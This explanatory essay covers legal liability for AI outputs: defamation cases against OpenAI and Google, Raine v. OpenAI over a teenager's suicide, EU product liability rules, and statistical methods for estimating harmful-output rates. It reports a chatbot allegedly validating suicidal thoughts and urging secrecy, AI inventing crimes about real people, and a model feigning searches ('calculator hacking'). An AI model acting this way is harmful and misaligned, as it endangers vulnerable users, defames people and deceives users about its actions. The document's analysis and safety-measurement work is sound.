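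Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a chatbot that it knew would sometimes invent facts. The court replied that this would be strict liability, or liability without carelessness, and that no company could then operate a language model, however hard it tried to prevent errors. The court seems right on this point. A known error rate makes it foreseeable that the model will produce a false statement about somebody, but negligence also requires that the company failed to take a precaution that a careful company would have taken.

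So the error rate neither excuses the false statement nor proves that OpenAI was at fault. To prove fault, Walters needed a comparison, for example with a version of ChatGPT that kept refusing to summarise a document it couldn't open. Dori, a technology lawyer, quotes the opinion of OpenAI's expert that Riehl's prompting and his decision to ignore the warnings "contributed to the non-factual output". That may well be true, but a developer can also work on refusals that give way when a user asks again.

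*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is problematic because a company of its size largely sets that practice. Even if OpenAI does more than its competitors, they may all be doing too little.

A low error rate helps the developer on fault, because it suggests that the developer took care. But it also gives readers good reason to believe what they read, which weakens the developer's defence on meaning. As models become more accurate, a defence that relies on readers' distrust should get harder to sustain.

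### Twenty-two accusations in Delaware

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI products made about him between August and October 2025. They included accusations that he had committed rape and stalking, had been convicted of assault, and had shot a man in the leg. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the claim (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026).

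Her decision doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. At this stage a Delaware court takes the complaint's allegations as true and asks only whether the claimant could possibly win. Walters's case survived the same stage before he lost. The judge also didn't decide whether Google was the speaker, because Google had assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

The main dispute was about who had received the statements. Starbuck named his children and colleagues as recipients, and described two people who had approached him in 2025. One, a woman, asked whether the assault allegations were true. The other believed, based on a Google AI answer, that he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the U.S. Capitol. He also alleged that false statements had reached 2,843,917 users, a number he got from Google's own AI.

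Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to distrust everything its AI produced about him except this number. The judge thought it at least possible that the system kept track of its users and had reported the number correctly, and she used it to infer that some of them had received the 22 statements. That was a generous inference, even for this stage. A model's answer about its own past answers is another sample, and the model can invent a number as easily as a conviction. Repeated prompting would be a simple check. If the figure came from a record, it should stay the same or creep upwards, while an invented one would probably change from answer to answer. (A stable figure would prove less, since a model can repeat the same invention.)

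Google relied on *Walters* and on its own disclaimers. Judge Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he had read, whereas she had no record of which disclaimers Starbuck's readers saw. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief would therefore have mattered less there, although it would still have been relevant to how much harm the statement did.

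The biggest difference from *Walters* is that Starbuck had complained. He posted about false statements by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and exchanged emails with a Google employee. Google's legal department then received two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge had not seen the letters, but she accepted that they might have identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible people at Google might have done nothing. If Starbuck proves that, he will have evidence that Google knew about these particular accusations, which is much stronger than evidence that it knew its models make mistakes.

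### An AI Overview that began with "Yes"

Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a model writes above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, a user in Germany searched for a publisher's name and the word *Betrugsmasche*, meaning "scam". The Overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. Google's search box had suggested the second word, so the query was not contrived. A second search six days later produced a different text with similar accusations. The model had apparently mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. One of its cited sources, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

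The Munich Regional Court ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026). *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law traditionally treats a search engine as only indirectly liable for other people's content. The court held Google directly liable because the Overview was Google's own statement. The model had evaluated the sources, arranged the answer under its own headings and connected the publisher with companies that none of the linked pages associated with it. Only Google could influence the algorithms that did this.

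Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to check a statement does not normally excuse it, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate. The Overview was complete on its own, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody treated Overviews as unreliable and checked every link. The same argument could apply to OpenAI's warning below the text box.

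The court did not require proof that Google had been careless, and it did not count how many people had read the text. It accepted saved copies of the Overviews, attached to emails, and a printed results page as proof that Google had displayed the text. It refused to ban one phrase because neither saved Overview contained it.

By the time of the hearing, the same search produced a harmless Overview that warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that this removed the danger of repetition. The Munich court disagreed, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. Unpredictability thus hurt Google, whereas it had helped OpenAI in *Walters* because nobody at OpenAI could have known what Riehl would read.

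The ruling is an interim injunction, and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal. Days later, a Berlin court took the opposite view of Overviews, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. The court held that Google does not present the text as its own and has no "decisive influence" over it. The Berlin case was a trade mark dispute about links to cheaper imitations of perfumes, so the judges did not have to consider an accusation that appeared in none of the sources.

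### From one reader to a number of readers

Under the Delaware rules, one outside reader is enough for publication, much as one UK user was enough for Getty. The number of readers affects the damages, because a reputation suffers more when more people believe the accusation, but an accusation read by one person who was about to hire the victim can do more damage than one read by a hundred strangers. In England, a single reader may not be enough for defamation, because the claimant has to show serious harm to reputation. Inforrm doubts that one reader who disbelieved the statement would meet that test.

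If $N$ people ask about someone and a share $p$ of the answers contain the accusation, about $Np$ people will read it. The table uses an invented rate of 3 in 1,000 and assumes that each person asks once and gets an independent sample.

| People who ask | Expected readers of the accusation | Chance of at least one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| 500,000 | 1,500 | Practically 100% |

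It may be unclear whether anyone read an accusation about a private person. Someone almost certainly read it if it was about a celebrity, so the argument will be about how many people did.

The number of people who read a statement in a newspaper is fairly easy to estimate, because every copy carries the same words. Judge Adams cited a court's observation that a claimant need not show that anyone read an article in a circulated periodical, because the law presumes that someone did. That presumption is harder to justify for a chatbot, because millions of people can use it without any of them receiving a particular sentence. A person who asks "Who is he?" may also be far less likely to see an accusation than one who asks "What crimes has he committed?"

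Outsiders usually know neither $N$ nor $p$. Suppose they can establish only that between 5,000 and 50,000 people asked, and that between 1 and 10 in 1,000 answers contained the accusation. The number of readers could then be from 5 to 500. Starbuck's figure of 2.8 million counts users who received some falsehood about him, so even if it is accurate, the number who received a particular one of the 22 statements could be much smaller.

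### Logs, repeated prompts and notice

The company's logs are the best evidence of publication, because they can show the exact text, the time and the account that received it. Courts have ordered companies to keep and produce such logs in copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a judge kept in force an order to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, and OpenAI (2025) later objected to an order to hand over 20 million logs.

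A random sample of logs would be of little use to someone in Starbuck's position. If 150 people received an accusation and the sample contains one conversation in 1,000, it has an 86% chance of missing all 150. The company would have to search the whole archive for the person's name, which would also expose far fewer unrelated conversations than a random sample would. Even a complete search wouldn't show whether users believed the answer or repeated it to others, or how many people saw it, since one account may belong to a family or an office.

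Repeated prompting can show that a model makes the accusation and how often it does so in response to particular questions, but not that anyone else asked them. If Starbuck alone had obtained all 22 false statements, none would count as published. The Munich Overviews changed within months, so a late test can also miss an accusation that people had received. Estimating a rate from such tests has its own difficulties, but one new example is enough for a claimant who only needs to discredit the company's claim to have fixed the problem. The Munich publisher did roughly this when a search on 10 February, eight days after its lawyers had written to Google, produced a similar Overview.

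Notice establishes what the company knew and when. The Munich judges thought that a duty to check an Overview might arise only after someone complained, but the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. They also said that Google could have compared the Overview with the pages it cited. That comparison is not possible when a model answers from memory, as ChatGPT did for Riehl, but a company can still block an accusation it knows is false.

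A notice about one accusation may not cover the next. Blocking the Capitol riot story would not have stopped the model from inventing the shooting. But a company that has received several complaints about different inventions has reason to suspect that its model is unreliable about this person in general. It might then restrict biographical answers about him, although this would also withhold true ones.

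It also matters whether people read the statement before or after the company was notified. Suppose logs show that 100 people read an accusation before the company received a complaint and 50 read it afterwards. If the company's only fault was failing to act on the complaint, that failure cannot have caused the first 100 to read it. Google raised this point about the two people who approached Starbuck. He had said only that they approached him some time in 2025, so they might have read the statements before his letters arrived. Judge Adams inferred for now, in Starbuck's favour, that they read them afterwards, but at trial Starbuck would need their names and the dates on which they used Google's AI.

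## A chatbot's messages before a suicide

A chatbot's messages can contribute to a user's suicide only through the user's own decision, whereas a false accusation can damage a man's reputation without his doing anything. No experiment on the model can rerun the user's decision. The best-known lawsuit of this kind is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

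### The Raines' allegations and OpenAI's answer

The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's law firm, sets out their claims. According to the Raines, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. They allege that the model, GPT-4o, validated those thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a note. When he wrote that he wanted somebody to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep it from his family. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that the company never stopped a conversation.

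The Raines call the death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and don't treat these replies as unlucky samples. They blame OpenAI's design choices, including a memory that kept personal details, human-like expressions of empathy and excessive agreement with users. They also blame two changes to OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. It then instructed ChatGPT to stay in the conversation, encourage people to seek support and provide crisis resources. In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

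OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also cited his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

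In February 2026, a judge grouped the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them until a new judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible. No court seems to have ruled on causation yet.

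The plaintiffs who asked for the grouping argued that their cases involved the same version of the same product. A single court could therefore examine general causation once, by asking whether GPT-4o's design tends to make suicidal thoughts worse. Each family would still have to prove singular causation. Five of the eight cases in the original request were about deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), and five people's histories aren't enough to establish how often a chatbot does harm. The Raines quote a much larger number, an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that about 1,500 people who die by suicide each week had probably talked about it with ChatGPT. That isn't a measure of how often ChatGPT does harm either, because it would include people whose deaths ChatGPT did nothing to bring about and leaves out anyone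 ChatGPT helped to save.

### When the user makes the last decision

In law, an intervening act is one that happens between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A chatbot's message and the user's decision can both be but-for causes of a death, but the decision, as an intervening act, can prevent the message from being a proximate cause. Hart and Honoré thought that a free, deliberate act by somebody who understands the situation normally breaks the chain of causation, and courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act.

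Courts make exceptions when the decision was not free in that sense. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant could be liable for a suicide if the carelessness had caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person could still control the impulse.

Courts also make an exception when the defendant's job was to prevent the act. A hospital that must protect a suicidal patient can hardly be excused because the patient did what the hospital was supposed to prevent. California's supreme court held in 1968 that a hospital owed such a patient reasonable care, but in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) it refused to place a similar duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man.

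The Raines say that ChatGPT had become Adam's "confidant and therapist". A confidant without a therapist's training sounds more like the pastors than the hospital, which helps OpenAI. But the pastors were accused mainly of failing to send the young man to a psychiatrist, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies made their son's situation worse. A defendant can be liable for making things worse even without a special duty to help.

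An intervening act is also less likely to break the chain of causation if the defendant could foresee it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so that would be about a million people a week. OpenAI published the estimate after Adam's death, but a company with so many users could have expected some of them to be suicidal. The Raines also need evidence about what OpenAI knew before April 2025 to show that it could have expected the model to answer those users badly. The flagged messages would be evidence about Adam in particular, if anyone at OpenAI saw them or should have.

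Clear evidence in a chat log that a user was in danger makes the death more foreseeable, but it also makes it easier for the company to argue that the death would have happened anyway. The Raines themselves quote a message in which Adam said he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Yet most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so a long history doesn't make a death inevitable. It may even make a person more sensitive to a harmful reply. OpenAI's evidence is therefore relevant to how high the risk already was, but much less relevant to how much the messages added.

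### More than 100 referrals

A large number of protective replies doesn't show that a few harmful ones had no effect, just as a pharmacist's hundred correct doses don't show that a later lethal dose was harmless. The number of protective replies is also hard to interpret without knowing how many replies should have included a referral. A hundred is about a quarter of 377, but the two counts come from opposing sides and may not refer to the same exchanges.

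How much the referrals matter to the but-for test depends on what would have replaced the harmful reply. If a better model would have given one more referral, OpenAI can reasonably argue that it would probably have made no more difference than the earlier ones. If a better model would have ended the conversation, or the company would have had a person review it, the earlier referrals are poor evidence that the outcome would have been the same, because neither step had been tried. The Raines rely on alternatives like these, alleging that OpenAI could already stop conversations and did so when users asked for copyrighted text.

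Another possibility is that the referrals kept Adam safer for a time. ChatGPT could then have lowered his risk overall and still have contributed to his death through a particular reply, much as the golfer's slice made a hole-in-one less likely but put the ball in the cup. Or the protective replies may have built trust that made him take a later harmful one more seriously. We can't determine which of these happened by counting the replies.

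### One message

The quoted messages come from chat logs, and both sides accept that Adam was using ChatGPT. If complete, the logs largely settle what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether Adam would have died without the alleged fault.

An investigator could study a single reply by resampling it a hundred times from the same point in the conversation, with the same stored memories. If 95 of the samples were safe, the actual reply was an unlucky sample. If only five were safe, almost any sample would have been harmful, and the cause is more likely to lie in the earlier conversation or the model's training.

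But the investigator has to stop after that one reply. Adam's next message responded to the text he had read, and nobody knows what he would have written after reading something else. Macar and colleagues could run their blackmail scenario to the end a hundred times because only the model acted in it. Another language model could play the user, but its replies would not be evidence of what a particular teenager would have done.

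### A long conversation

A long conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If each of 377 replies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 31%. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would be about 98%.

This calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate may rise because every earlier message becomes part of the prompt for the next reply. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. For example, a model might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but "after many messages over a long period of time" give an answer that breaks the rules. The Raines cite OpenAI's test results for requests about self-harm, in which GPT-4o responded correctly to 100% of single prompts but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. If the two tests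 used different requests, length may not explain the whole drop.

The conversation can change the user as well as the model. The Raines allege that Adam came to depend on ChatGPT and drew away from his family. A test that grades replies one at a time wouldn't detect this effect. A filter that checks one message at a time can likewise miss what earlier messages reveal. The last photograph Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's moderation tool, although months of messages had made its meaning plain. In a later update, OpenAI called recognising risk that "only becomes clear over time" a difficult, long-term challenge.

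### A design decision

Testing the claim about the guidelines requires imagining the same boy talking to a version of ChatGPT that still followed the refusal rule. The Raines point out that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, before the February revision, to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. This is weak evidence about the revision's effect, because a worsening crisis could have caused the extra use. Comparing many similar users before and after the change would give better evidence, and releasing the change gradually to randomly chosen users would be better still. Only OpenAI is likely to have such data.

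A new sentence in the guidelines changes the model's answers only if the company trains or instructs the model to follow it. So the Raines need to show that both the guidelines and the model's behavior changed.

It is also unclear whether the old rule was safer. A flat refusal doesn't refer the user to help, and a refused user may look elsewhere. Some of the 100 referrals that OpenAI cites may have resulted from the May 2024 guidelines, which asked for crisis resources. The Raines call the loss of reliability in long conversations a distraction from the decision to drop the refusal rule. But if training becomes less effective as a conversation gets longer, training to refuse might have become less effective too. A program outside the model that ended the chat would not have had this problem, so the lack of such a program is a stronger complaint than the change in the guidelines.

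### From 77% to 91%

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes an automated test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. The previous version of GPT-5 scored 77% for compliance with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and the updated version scored 91%. The failure rate was therefore about 2.6 times as high for the previous version, at 23% compared with 9%.

| What OpenAI compared | Reported result | Ratio of failure rates |
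|---|---|---|
| Previous and updated GPT-5, automated test on hard conversations | 77% and 91% compliant | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o and updated GPT-5, clinicians' ratings on hard conversations | 52% fewer undesired answers | 2.1 |
| Real conversations before and after the update and other new safeguards | An estimated 65% fewer failures | 2.9 |

All three ratios are above two, the threshold some American courts use to decide whether an exposure probably caused a disease. These ratios do not show that the older models more than doubled anyone's risk of death.

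OpenAI chose the hard conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It counts any answer that does not fully comply with its guidelines as a failure, so a failure can be much less serious than encouraging a suicide. Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time, which leaves some doubt about whether the ratio in the middle row is above two. That row is also the only one that names GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

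Even a perfect measurement of bad answers would not measure deaths. Let $b$ be a person's risk of death over some period if the model answers well, and let $d$ be the extra risk from a bad answer. If a model answers badly with probability $f$, the person's risk is $b + fd$. The older version of GPT-5 then multiplies the risk, relative to the newer one, by

$$\frac{b + 0.23d}{b + 0.09d}$$

This exceeds 2 only if $0.05d > b$, that is, if a bad answer adds more than 20 times the risk the person already faced. If a bad answer added only as much risk as the person already faced ($d = b$), the older version would raise the risk of death by 13%. In ordinary use, bad answers should be rarer. With failure rates of 2.3% and 0.9%, their ratio is still 2.6, but $d$ would have to be more than 200 times $b$ for the risk of death to double.

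Once a log shows that someone received a bad answer, that person's risk was $b + d$, which is more than double the original risk $b$ whenever $d$ is greater than $b$. But nobody knows $d$. Researchers can't ethically give suicidal people harmful answers at random, and comparing users who happened to receive them with users who didn't is unreliable, because people in greater danger are probably more likely to ask the questions that produce such answers.

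### New European rules on proof

A claimant who can't measure the effect of a bad answer may still win if the law puts the burden of proof on the company. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does this in some circumstances, for products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, including GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. It is less clear which rules apply when a company keeps updating a chatbot that it launched before the cutoff.

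The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A better version doesn't prove a defect, so the improvement from 77% to 91% would not by itself show that the earlier GPT-5 was defective.

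If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. For a chatbot, this could include logs, test results and records of design changes. The request has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the company present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if the company handed over a mass of raw moderation scores.

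If a company fails to disclose such evidence, courts must presume that its product was defective. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. The malfunction rule doesn't help when the cause of a suicide is disputed, because the claimant would first have to prove that the malfunction caused it.

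Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the harm if the harm is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Suppose a court finds a chatbot defective because it encourages suicidal users to act on their thoughts. Suicide is the typical result of such a defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused the user's suicide. The company would then have to disprove causation with evidence like OpenAI's, about earlier risk and repeated referrals. Under the ordinary rule, that evidence only has to leave the claimant's case unproven.

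A further rule applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that each presumed fact is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter most when nobody can quantify a message's effect. If a company had good evidence that the defect was probably not necessary for a death, it could rebut the presumption of a causal link.

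Companies may argue that the rules don't cover harmful advice. Under the directive's preamble, software used over the internet is a product but information is not. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed dangerous health advice. A claimant would say that although a chatbot's answer is information, the defect lies in the software that generates it. That seems the better reading, since a chatbot's design determines what it is likely to write, while a newspaper prints what a columnist wrote. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

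Under the directive, a company can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act or omission, such as missing a call for help, contributed to the damage. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. The directive doesn't mention suicide, and national courts will have to decide whether a decision made in a mental health crisis counts as fault, especially when the alleged defect is that the product encouraged that decision.

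## Measuring how often a model produces a harmful output

OpenAI got the 77% and 91% figures for its suicide safeguards by running two versions of a model on difficult conversations and counting the answers that met its standard. Both sides in a lawsuit can use such counts, but what they prove depends on how the investigator chose the prompts and who decided which outputs were harmful.

### What repeated sampling estimates

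Repeated sampling estimates an average over two kinds of chance: which prompt a user types and which answer the model draws. Let $D$ be a distribution of prompts, $M$ a model with fixed decoding settings such as temperature, and $h$ a judge, human or automatic, that gives a harmful output a 1 and any other output a 0. The harm rate is

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\,[h(y)]$$

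An investigator can estimate how often a model produces a harmful output by drawing $N$ prompts, sampling one answer to each, and dividing the number of harmful answers, $k$, by $N$. This rate depends on the model, the prompts, the settings and the judge.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model produces a harmful output. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at about 1 in 8 million. For the most dangerous rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%.

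The result also depends on the sampling settings. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 such requests when it always chose its most likely token. When Angell and colleagues instead sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

That 74% also depends on the judge, a language model that scores answers on a five-step scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge's real error rate may be much lower, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

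Mistakes by the judge can also hide a difference between two models. Suppose an automatic judge catches every dangerous dose from the hospital's assistant but also flags 1% of the safe ones. The measured rates for the two versions would be about 13 and 11 per 1,000, instead of 3 and 1. The version with the higher rate would then look only 1.2 times as dangerous as the other, and a claimant who had to show a doubled risk would fail. Having a pharmacist check the dozen or so flagged answers in every thousand would fix this.

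### What a clean test can rule out

With a harm rate of $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs produce no harmful output is, as before, $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean runs of the hospital's assistant therefore leave an upper bound of 0.3%, which is the rate of the less careful version. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs, but a model whose true rate is 0.1% would produce no dangerous answers in 3,000 runs only 5% of the time. So a developer who wants to use a clean test to show that a model meets a limit needs a model much safer than the limit.

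In Getty's case, Stability made 4,000 pictures with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion and found no watermarks. By the same rule, the rate for each version could still have been as high as 3/4,000, or 0.075%. Users reportedly made 690 million pictures in just over a year, or nearly 2 million a day. At that volume, the number of watermarked pictures could have been anywhere from zero to about 1,500 a day.

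Even 0.075% is too low a bound, because the rule assumes independent runs. Stability used 1,000 prompts and made four pictures from each. Since the chance of a watermark depends so much on the prompt, three more clean pictures from a prompt that has already given one add little information. Suppose a share $f$ of prompts produce a watermark in half of their pictures and the rest never do. A prompt of the first kind gives four clean pictures only one time in 16, so the whole test comes out clean with probability

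$$\left(1-\tfrac{15}{16}f\right)^{1000}$$

This reaches 5% when $f$ is about 0.32%. The upper bound on the watermark rate is half of that, 0.16%, or about 3,200 pictures a day. If each prompt always or never produced a watermark, the four pictures from each prompt would count as one trial, and the bound would be 3/1,000, or 6,000 pictures a day. Stability would have learned more from 4,000 different prompts with one picture each. Even then, the bound would apply only to prompts like those in the collection.

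### Rare answers to a single prompt

By the same arithmetic, an investigator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once if its rate is 1 in 10,000. Measuring that rate precisely takes many more.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample from the unsafe version and then weight each answer $y_i$ by how much less likely the real model was to write it:

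$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose a certain harmful answer has probability $p = 1/10{,}000$ under the real model and $q = 1/10$ under the unsafe version. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be that answer. Each is weighted by $p/q = 0.001$, so the estimate of $p$ is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000. If we had drawn the 500 samples from the real model instead, the harmful answer would probably not have appeared.

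On the 313 harmful requests, the estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. In other tests, the method needed up to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller probabilities, down to 5 in a trillion for one request, but these are too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. The same is true of the 1 in 8 million for the request about xenophobia, though even a rough estimate is enough to show that it is far below 28%.

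The method requires access to the model's weights, so a patient suing over a commercial chatbot would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to use it.

### The most dangerous prompt among thousands

A company also needs to know what will happen when millions of people send prompts nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from small tests. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts seeking instructions for making it. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model under test would answer with one particular harmful sentence.

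They then used between 100 and 1,000 of a substance's prompts to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 others. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their forecast assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-b}$$

and they fit the constants $C$ and $b$ to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would then produce the harmful sentence about 4 times in 10,000, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that.

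When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. They also forecast the chance that a whole deployment would produce the harmful sentence at least once. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale.

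These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a harm will probably appear after release, but far too rough to compare the hospital's two versions, whose rates differ by a factor of three. They also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but people seeking dangerous instructions will change their prompts when the first ones fail.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that estimates how often random prompts make a model write at extreme length or repeat itself, without access to the model's internals. These failures waste computing power but don't injure anyone. To find the prompts that cause them, RARETRAP builds 1,000 random prompts from the vocabulary of a second, usually smaller model. It keeps the 10% that led to the longest answers, varies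 them to make a new set of 1,000 that are at least as bad, and repeats the process.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the longest tenth of answers had at least 492 tokens in the first set, 1,022 in the second and 2,243 in the third. In the fourth set, 233 of 1,000 answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching it is therefore $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233$, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The search took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number of runs.

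The result depends heavily on how the random prompts are made. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano model reached 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.9% of the time with prompts built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a model has an intrinsic failure rate and warn that their figures do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour. Researchers can still use the figures to rank models, as long as every model gets the same prompts.

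### Replaying real conversations

Prompts from real users are the best basis for estimating what users will experience. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. OpenAI takes a conversation that a user had with an older model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, OpenAI applies the same check to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those found before release.

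The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The predictions for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the real rates were examined, although the method had been improved after the model's release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error in the rates predicted by its simulation was a factor of 1.5. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the forbidden-content categories, where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test 54%.

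For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's did almost as well as the simulation. This simple forecast was closer to the actual rate in 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful when rates changed, and it beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, rather than to changes in what users asked. An investigator who reruns a model outside the service a patient used could make the same kind of error.

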